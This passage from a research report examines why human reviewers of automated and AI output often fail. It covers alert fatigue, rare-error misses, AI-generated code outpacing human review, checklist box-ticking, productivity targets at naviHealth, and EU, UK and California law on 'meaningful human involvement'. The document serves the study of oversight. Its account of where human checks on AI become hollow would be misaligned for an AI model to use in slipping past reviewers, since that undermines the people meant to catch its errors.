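A heavy caseload can also mean more interruptions within each case. In the study of clinical reminders described earlier, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that the total amount of work had no effect on acceptance. Clinicians with more visits a year than the median accepted 21.8% of reminders, and the others accepted 20.6%. The gap was much wider when clinicians were compared by reminders per visit. Those above the median accepted 15.8%, and those below it accepted 26.7%.

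Ancker and colleagues counted visits and patients per year but didn't measure how long each visit lasted. A clinician may see twice as many patients because she works twice as many days, so their result doesn't show that rushed clinicians respond as well as others do. Their evidence about repetition is better. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance.

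Dismissing a repeated alert is often sensible, since the clinician may have considered the same warning last month, but she may also stop noticing when a warning is new. Clinicians in the study typically received about 1,000 alerts a year about drug interactions and allergies, nearly a third of them repeats, and accepted fewer than 1%. The alerts therefore can't have changed many prescriptions, even if most of the dismissals were correct.

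Later evidence supports this but is not strong. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* summarises a survey of NHS nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10. The survey relied partly on the nurses' own reports and covered only one point in time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff blamed alert fatigue on time pressure, too much information and alerts that appeared while they were busy with something else. One clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and immediately getting an alert about resuscitation, which was not a priority at that moment.

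### Rare errors

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear, even with plenty of time and few interruptions. In the image-search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues described earlier, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rare. A common explanation is that people learn that "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, so they stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

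The effect also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. These were too few to make cancer noticeably more common, and radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed about 12%. Since experts read the same images both times, the difference probably came from how often they expected to find cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

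Slowing people down doesn't seem to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they increased false alarms.

A better AI system may make the people who review its drafts worse at finding the remaining faults. If one draft in 100 is faulty, a caseworker who reads 56 a day will get a faulty one about every two days. If one in 1,000 is faulty, she will get one about every 18 working days. Almost every draft she reads will be sound, which may lead her to expect no faults.

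The office would still be better off with the more accurate system. On Wolfe's figures, a reviewer of 1,000 cases would miss 35 of 500 faults if half the cases were faulty, but only three of ten if one in 100 was. She would catch a smaller share of the faults when they were rare, so the office should not assume that her earlier catch rate still holds. The 30% figure may not apply directly to grant decisions, because reading a file is different from searching an image.

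### Code review when output doubles

AI is now multiplying the work that reaches reviewers at software companies. Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before somebody merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to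 61.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest more quickly. But some reviewers may have read carefully before approving without comment, and about half of pull requests already received such approvals before the increase.

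The company kept up with the increase in pull requests mainly by letting more of them skip human review. Those with no human review rose from 11% of the total to 32% of a much larger total, so there were roughly nine times as many. Some of these were deliberate, because the company had begun to let AI review and automatic approval handle certain changes. Changes that received a written human comment still moved slowly. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, at least 114 hours at its peak and at least 73 hours in 2026.

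This evidence comes from only one company, with unlimited AI budgets, but other research also finds less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between contributors. For "fleet operators", a category of heavily automated contributors, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without an explicit review.

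*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people. He et al. found about 9% more human comments on AI-authored changes than on comparable changes by the same author in the same month. These findings are compatible with a decline in review, because a reviewer may look harder at an AI's change than at a colleague's and still have less time for both than she had two years ago.

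Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing numbers of pull requests push teams towards AI review. In the paper's survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which also takes time.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

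He and colleagues found little sign that quality had suffered. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the product, fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

The merge rate, like the approval rates discussed earlier, is very weak evidence of how carefully people reviewed. He et al. also warn that it is a poor guide to quality once review becomes lenient. The rate may have fallen to 85% because reviewers rejected more changes or because developers abandoned more experiments.

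The revert rate is better evidence because it depends on what happens after the merge. If reviewers had begun letting through many obvious faults they used to catch, developers would probably have had to undo more changes. The study also found that authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-authored change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may have just been busier. Together, these results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

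The revert rate can stay the same even when reviewers catch a smaller share of faults. Suppose 10% of proposed changes contain a serious fault, reviewers catch 40% of those, and developers later reverse a third of the faulty changes that get through. For every 1,000 proposed changes, 60 faulty ones reach the product and developers reverse 20. Now suppose that better AI tools reduce the share of faulty changes to 7.5%, while hurried reviewers catch only 20% of them. Again, 60 get through and developers reverse 20, so the revert rate is the same even though reviewers are half as effective.

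The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays flat. If the company in this example proposes 3.1 times as many changes, about 186 faulty ones reach the product for every 60 that did before. Developers reverse only the changes they notice are faulty, and they may repair some of those without reversing them. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may cause no trouble until someone has to change it.

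The rates may also have stayed flat because human review was never catching many of these faults, in which case the company lost little by doing less of it. The company could test this by planting known defects in pull requests and comparing how many its reviewers catch in busy and quiet weeks.

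## What do organisations reward, and how does that shape review?

An organisation has reasons not to test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. A test costs more than simply recording that a named person approved everything, and the result may alarm people. If reviewers caught only 20% of the errors, managers would have to explain that figure to customers and perhaps to regulators, who may have been content with the record.

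### Procedures adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that legitimacy explains why organisations adopt procedures that don't make their work more efficient. Laws, professions and public opinion establish what a proper organisation looks like, and an organisation that meets these expectations finds it easier to get money and support, whether or not its procedures work.

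But a standard procedure often suits particular cases badly, and an organisation that enforced it strictly would mostly produce evidence of its own failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations avoid this by "decoupling", or keeping the formal procedure separate from the daily work. These organisations leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and inspect very little, while staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job in good faith.

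The director of the grants office might add the caseworker's checkpoint because the public expects a person to decide who gets a hardship grant. The office would then count how many drafts its staff confirmed, but not how many of those were wrong. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mostly where outsiders can't easily judge the product, as in schools and government offices. A family refused a grant, for example, may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

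The work behind the procedure can still be good, because committed staff often sort problems out informally. For example, a caseworker might ring a colleague about an odd payslip and still type "subject to applicable policy".

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own control systems instead of the work itself, so organisations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. Sometimes they keep the audit separate from the work. In other cases the audit "colonises" the work, and staff come to treat the paperwork as the job. If this happened to a checkpoint, every audit would add more boxes to the form, until the caseworker spent her six minutes filling them in instead of reviewing the case.

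Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to laws that banned discrimination but didn't specify how to comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. In a 2011 study, she and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment. She called the result symbolic compliance, though she acknowledged that some of the structures also did real good. By the same process, if a law required human oversight without defining it, organisations would add sign-offs, and courts might gradually treat a sign-off as oversight.

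Edelman's theory has the most serious implications, because courts could end up protecting a hollow checkpoint. It also has direct evidence, whereas Meyer and Rowan offered examples but no test. None of these writers gives a reliable way to predict which checkpoints will be hollow. Looking at one procedure that many organisations adopted under different conditions helps with that.

### The surgical safety checklist

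Thousands of hospitals have adopted the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist or a version of it. The operating team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items have a plain answer, such as whether the patient has a known allergy. Others require thought, such as when the surgeon tells the team which steps are critical and how much blood the patient may lose. We can't learn about automation bias from the checklist, because the team is checking its own work, not a machine's.

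Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, and the death rate fell by almost half. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the introduction of checklists at nearly every hospital performing surgery in the province and found no significant fall in the death rate.

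| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How it arrived | Local project leader, management support, feedback on weaknesses | Government plan to publish each hospital's compliance, no formal team training required |
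| Evidence of use | All six safety steps that researchers tracked took place for 57% of patients, up from 34% | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The pilot study's result is based on roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it. At its four hospitals in high-income countries, which are the most like Ontario's, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, and chance could explain the drop. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything close to a halving.

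### Ticked boxes and performed checks

Ontario hospitals typically chose a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to determine whether the team had completed the checklist for each operation. Each hospital reported its completion rate, and the government published it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted these near-perfect figures in an editorial on the Ontario study.

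There is good reason to doubt records of checklist compliance. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist for these operations, but no team performed every item in that part, and the average was four out of thirteen.

Hospitals in Colorado also reported that the checklist was standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 observations from ten of them. Only 71% of observers said the doctors took an active part. Another 9% said most of the team didn't pay attention, and 4% said the team was "just going through the motions".

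Teams at all ten hospitals were poor at discussing how long the operation would take, how much blood the patient might lose and what worried the anaesthetist, all of which require thinking about the particular patient. But they were also poor at displaying essential scans, so the difficulty of thinking can't be the whole explanation. American research published by AHRQ (2024), a federal agency that funds healthcare quality research, also found that teams completed discrete procedural prompts more often than other parts of the checklist. Those teams completed at least 80% of the items in only about half of operations.

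*Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, suggests that the Colorado results are not unusual. Teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but completion varied widely. They completed the last part, which is done before the patient leaves the room, less than half the time. A hospital that counts started checklists will therefore get a much higher figure than one that counts finished ones.

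Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this gap between records and practice, but the gap doesn't prove that hospitals adopted the checklist for show. Levy and colleagues blamed poor introduction of the checklist and poor communication about it. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital where everyone expected the surgeon to lead the checklist but nobody had specified the surgeon's role. The hospital adapted the list to its own needs, defined what each item meant and standardised how teams carried it out. Adherence then rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. Staff had apparently been confused, though they may also have been indifferent.

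A team may skip a checklist item because someone has already done the check. The anaesthetist may have asked about allergies an hour earlier and seen no point in asking again. An observer who scores only what the team says aloud would record this as a failure.

### Why did the same checklist have different results?

The checklist may never have worked as well as the pilot study suggested. Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own earlier results, so anything else that improved in those months would make the checklist look more effective. They kept the study under a year to limit this risk, and found that having a data collector in the operating room made no difference to the result. But staff at a pilot hospital may try harder throughout a study, even when no data collector is in the room.

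The results for individual hospitals add to the doubt. At one, teams already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The benefit may have come from the new team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, or complications may have fallen for reasons that had little to do with the checklist.

The evidence is mixed on another possible explanation, that Ontario introduced the checklist too quickly. More than a third of the hospitals started in April 2010, the first month covered by the published compliance figures, which looks very much like adopting a procedure for outsiders. But Urbach and colleagues found that the hospitals that had started earlier did no better than the rest, and 97 of the 101 had run some kind of educational programme or special effort.

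The two camps argued about this in the BMJ in 2019, in Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and his co-author Atul Gawande objected that the Ontario analysis came only three months after the checklist arrived. This objection is weak, because Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter intervals, and the pilot study had found its large benefit with data collected from the first week of use.

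Haynes and Gawande are more convincing when they point out that Ontario's figures included many minor procedures, such as eye operations, where few patients die. About 61% of the operations were on patients who didn't stay in hospital. But even among patients who did stay, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could be chance.

The remaining explanation is authority. A checklist can prevent an error only if the person who notices it speaks up and the surgeon listens. A junior nurse who thinks the wrong scan is on the screen may have to interrupt someone who can damage her career. If she stays silent, the team can complete every item and still operate on the wrong knee.

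Neither Haynes nor Urbach measured whether junior staff felt able to stop an operation, so their studies can't settle this, but other research makes it plausible. In 2003, Amy Edmondson published a study of 16 operating-room teams learning a new heart surgery technique. Members of the teams that adopted it successfully tended to find it easy to speak up, and the most effective surgeons played down differences in status. AHRQ likewise found that teamwork and surgeons' support for the checklist were associated with better use of it. Both findings are correlations, and a good surgeon may improve teamwork and results separately.

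### Later evidence on the checklist

Urbach and Dimick describe the only randomised trial published at that time, which introduced the checklist in stages at two hospitals. Complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. Urbach and Dimick criticise the trial because the researchers knew which patients had the checklist and left out patients whose teams hadn't used it. Teams may skip the checklist in the most desperate emergencies, so leaving those patients out could make it look better than it was.

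Results from a Dutch hospital show how large such a distortion can be. Its teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower in those operations and 57% higher in operations where the team didn't complete it at all. The checklist couldn't plausibly have caused both changes, and Urbach and colleagues think differences between the patients and teams probably explain much of the gap.

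Scotland provides better evidence for the checklist. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% there during a national safety programme in which the checklist was central. There was no such fall among patients in hospital for other reasons, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But the programme included other measures, and the comparison can't isolate the checklist's effect.

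In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme with coaching and team training, and fell most in those whose teamwork improved most. Across the state, deaths did not fall significantly. Haynes and Gawande accept that hospitals able to finish such a programme may have been improving anyway. Gawande declares that he earns royalties from writing about checklists and other ways to improve healthcare.

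Checklist programmes with management support have a better record than mandates alone, but they don't always succeed. Roybal, Tsao and colleagues note in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children’s Surgery* that a checklist-based improvement programme in Michigan reduced neither complications nor deaths. Haynes and Gawande report that an early requirement in England, introduced without much support, led to very high rates of documentation but patchy actual use.

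The safest lesson for human checkpoints in general is that an organisation that rewards completed forms will get them, but can find out whether anyone did the checks only by watching or testing. Salgado, Barber and Danic used audio recordings of the checklist to score how fully the team had carried it out.

### UnitedHealth and the 1% target

Ontario's government rewarded a completed form, but at least it didn't tell surgeons what to conclude. A target can also reward a particular answer.

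The American health insurer UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimated how long an older patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that managers had told employees to keep these stays within 1% of the software's prediction, down from an earlier target of 3%. STAT also reported that employees who strayed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal.

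A 1% target leaves almost no room for judgement. If the software predicts a stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's average, someone with 50 such patients could exceed the predictions by only ten days in total. One patient who needed another eleven days after a fall would put the employee over the target, unless other patients went home early.

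Cigna's PxDx system, described earlier, made it easy for doctors to deny claims without reading them. The reported target at naviHealth would instead have made it risky for employees to act on what they had read. An employee could study the file, see that the patient couldn't yet climb the stairs at home, and still recommend ending the stay to protect her job.

Such a target can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If employees end stays on the predicted day, the software's predictions will closely match the recorded lengths of stay. A manager who used those records to check its accuracy would mostly be measuring how closely employees followed the predictions.

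UnitedHealth replied that it didn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. It said the tool was a guide to help families and carers plan for the care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be true of the formal procedure even if STAT's account is also true, because the doctor who signed a denial may have relied on an employee with a target to meet.

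An insurer also has a legitimate interest in consistency. Some employees might otherwise approve unnecessarily long stays, which cost money and can be bad for patients. But agreement with a prediction is a poor measure of whether a stay was the right length. The company could have looked at what happened to patients afterwards, such as how many fell at home or returned to hospital.

Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that nH Predict had an error rate of about 90%, based on how often patients won when they challenged a denial. Like the appeal figures in the Cigna case, this figure may greatly overstate the share of all denials that were wrong.

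In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the patients pursue two, for breach of contract and of the duty to act in good faith. The judge allowed those two partly because the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge didn't decide whether the company had broken that promise, and UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing.

### What makes disagreement possible

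A reviewer has a real choice only if she is free to say no. For the grants office, this means protecting the caseworker's reading time, not penalising her when a rejection delays a letter, acting on her rejections, and making sure she doesn't gain from approving. Evidence supports some of these conditions, but the case for others rests mostly on argument.

The best evidence supports keeping reviewers from profiting from favourable findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013. They randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors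 for accuracy.

The ordinary auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to pay alone. The ordinary auditors also had a stronger motive to mislead than most people who approve AI drafts.

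Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar separation for AI agents, so that the person overseeing an agent doesn't benefit from approving its output. This is hard to arrange when a developer uses a coding agent, because she wants the feature finished and also approves the agent's actions. Having a colleague approve them instead would remove some of the conflict, but the colleague would know less about the task and might have her own deadline.

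One reason to protect time for review is that nobody can read a six-minute file in twenty seconds. The evidence for giving reviewers more time than the reading requires is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, extra time alone did little to stop people following a wrong answer that was already on the screen. Gaube and colleagues list time and resources, along with clear responsibilities, among the organisational conditions for oversight, but they present a framework and do not test it.

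The case for removing penalties for delay rests mainly on argument. The calculations for the grants office showed that a reviewer may lose less time by missing a fault than by reporting it, and naviHealth employees described stronger pressure of the same kind. Mitchell and colleagues propose replacing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny with rewards for good oversight. They don't test this proposal, and neither the calculations nor the employees' accounts show how many more errors reviewers would catch without the penalties.

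Delay hurts people too. A family waiting for a hardship grant may not be able to pay the rent, and a caseworker who faced no pressure could leave difficult files for weeks. The office could put the time limit on the manager who receives a rejected draft. The caseworker would then lose nothing by sending a draft back, and somebody would still have to deal with it quickly.

The evidence that managers' responses matter comes from observing workplaces, not from experiments. It includes Edmondson's work on surgical teams and a 2007 study by James Detert and Ethan Burris of more than 3,000 employees at a restaurant chain. The 2007 study found that people were more likely to raise problems with managers they saw as open to ideas, but this may be partly because people who like speaking up judge their managers more kindly. Still, reviewers would probably stop rejecting drafts if the drafts always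 came back unchanged.

A manager could check this condition with little effort by going through last month's rejected drafts to see how many someone corrected, how many came back unchanged, and whether anyone told the caseworker why.

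## What does the law count as real human involvement?

A manager can look through last month's rejected drafts herself, but a judge or regulator usually sees a case long after the decision and knows it mainly from documents. If the family that was refused a hardship grant sued the office, the outcome could depend on whether the caseworker's tick counts as human involvement.

The oldest applicable rule depends only on whether a person took part. Regulators, courts and newer laws have added conditions about what that person could change, what they understood and what they considered. An office can prove the first two with documents, but the third is much harder to prove.

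### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision, such as refusing a benefit, has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a law authorises it, if it is necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

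In joint guidelines finalised in February 2018, the EU's data-protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid Article 22 with a single click by an employee. They wrote that an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely apply automated results without real influence on them. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2019 summary, the ICO added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation.

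The guidelines are influential but don't bind courts. Under them, the caseworker's tick probably wouldn't count as real human involvement because she never looked at the payslip, even though she had the authority to stop the letter.

### The Uber drivers

The best-known ruling on token involvement came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber, which has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said employees in a specialist risk team had made the decisions and that at least two of them had to agree.

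A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court held that the employees' part in the dismissals had been little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before dismissing them. In a conversation, a driver could have offered an innocent explanation that the software couldn't detect, though the conversation wouldn't have proved that anyone thought about the case.

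The first court found it enough that the procedure existed, but the second wanted evidence that the same procedure had made a difference to these drivers. Uber's requirement that two people agree didn't help, because two people can both approve a decision without thinking about it.

The appeal court could rule against Uber because the company couldn't show that its employees had done the thinking. The court didn't have to establish that they hadn't. Records can look the same after a careful review and a careless one, and the law can deal with this by putting the burden of proof on one side. The rule is fair to drivers, who can't see inside Uber's offices, but an organisation with careful reviewers and poor records could also lose under it.

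### A score that largely settles the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether calculating a credit score can itself count as a decision under Article 22. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score, and it described the method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it, because it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions.

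The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's final step counted, the customer would have no effective right to an explanation, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

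A court can apply this test by comparing credit scores with loan decisions. Such statistics are much easier to obtain than evidence of what the loan officer was thinking, which the test doesn't require. They don't distinguish a careless loan officer from a careful one who refuses most people with poor scores because she agrees with the scores, but under this test the customer has rights against the credit agency in both cases.

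The ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI system that drafts decisions for the office that uses it, but the judgment doesn't settle that.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

While Article 22 protects someone who faces a particular decision, the AI Act regulates the system before any decision goes wrong. Under Article 14, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate to the risk and the setting, those people must be able to:

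- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The organisation must also keep any system-generated logs it controls for at least six months.

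Together, the two articles deal well with information, competence and power. They do less to secure attention, because a reviewer can understand automation bias and still skim. Neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may handle or sets a share of errors she must catch. A grants office could give its caseworker good training, full authority and a well-designed screen, and then send her 200 drafts a day. A regulator might reasonably argue that the "necessary support" includes enough time to read, but that isn't explicit in the article.

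These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems used for purposes such as recruitment, credit or public benefits must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies have been drafting one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Regulators presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard meets the corresponding requirements. If the standard concentrates on what the screen displays and which buttons it has, providers could comply without finding out whether reviewers notice mistakes.

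### Is an approver an overseer?

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires an effective overseer, not just a person with a formal place in the loop. They define an effective overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, to reduce its risks substantially. By contrast, they read the wording of the GDPR's Article 22 as requiring only that a person was part of the decision, which a perfunctory click can satisfy.

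So someone who supervises a system without approving each decision may protect people better than someone who has to approve them all. Baum and Laux recognise that the approver is sometimes the only person available to oversee the system. In that case, they suggest having somebody else look for patterns across many decisions, because the approver is too involved in the process to judge it from a distance.

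They are right that requiring the caseworker's approval doesn't make her an overseer. But the contrast with Article 22 is weaker in practice than in wording, because the EU's regulators and the Amsterdam court had already refused to accept token involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act also contains a counterexample, since it treats one compulsory approval as a form of human oversight. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

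Baum and Laux say they are proposing clearer concepts, not interpreting the Act's terms, so a court could accept their distinction without accepting all its consequences. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough. Without one, an organisation can't be sure how effective its overseers have to be.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act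 that covers law enforcement, now contains the same definition.

The 2025 Act wrote the quality of the person's involvement into law, but it also made automation easier. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Most organisations can now automate significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, such as health data.

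Police and other law-enforcement bodies can sometimes withhold these safeguards, for example to protect national security. According to the government's guide, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The protection then depends entirely on this review, which the person affected may never hear about.

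The regulator set out its interpretation in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For a person's involvement to be meaningful, she should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
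- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

She has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. Spot checks aren't enough either, because the decisions nobody checked had no human involvement. If the grants office sent out small awards unread and checked a sample each month, the unchecked awards would be automated decisions, and the office would owe the applicants the safeguards.

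This guidance is not yet final. The ICO's *Technology* page gives winter 2026 as the publication date. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says the code probably won't take effect before 2027 and that courts will have to take it into account. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced.

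### Job applicants rejected at a glance

The regulator has looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools, which score applicants on their answers and test results. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of these employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager saw the scores and chose who went forward. But the evidence suggested that many of the decisions were in practice automated.

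In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions, even though she clicked to reject each one.

So a manager can make both kinds of decision on the same screen in the same morning, genuinely reviewing the successful candidate but not the rejected one, who has more reason to want a review. The ICO requires employers either to review every candidate properly or to treat the decisions as automated and apply the safeguards. Reviewing 500 applications at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, and many employers bought the software to avoid that work.

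The findings help show how these tools fit into ordinary work, but the ICO doesn't report how many managers behaved this way. It also says employers "could not consistently demonstrate" how they had stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores. Some managers may have read more than their employers could prove.

The regulator has started to apply the same ideas to AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes an October 2026 call for evidence in which the regulator told organisations to assess the whole workflow, not just a single decision. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. For example, if one agent gathers facts about a tenant, another scores them and a third drafts an eviction notice, a person who approves only the notice may not know that the first agent gathered facts about the wrong tenant. The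 regulator also wants organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened if an agent behaves unexpectedly. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, writes that guidance is due in spring 2027.

### California's rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also define what counts as human involvement. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on its use.

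The rules apply when a business uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If no one does all three, the business must notify people in advance, explain the system on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

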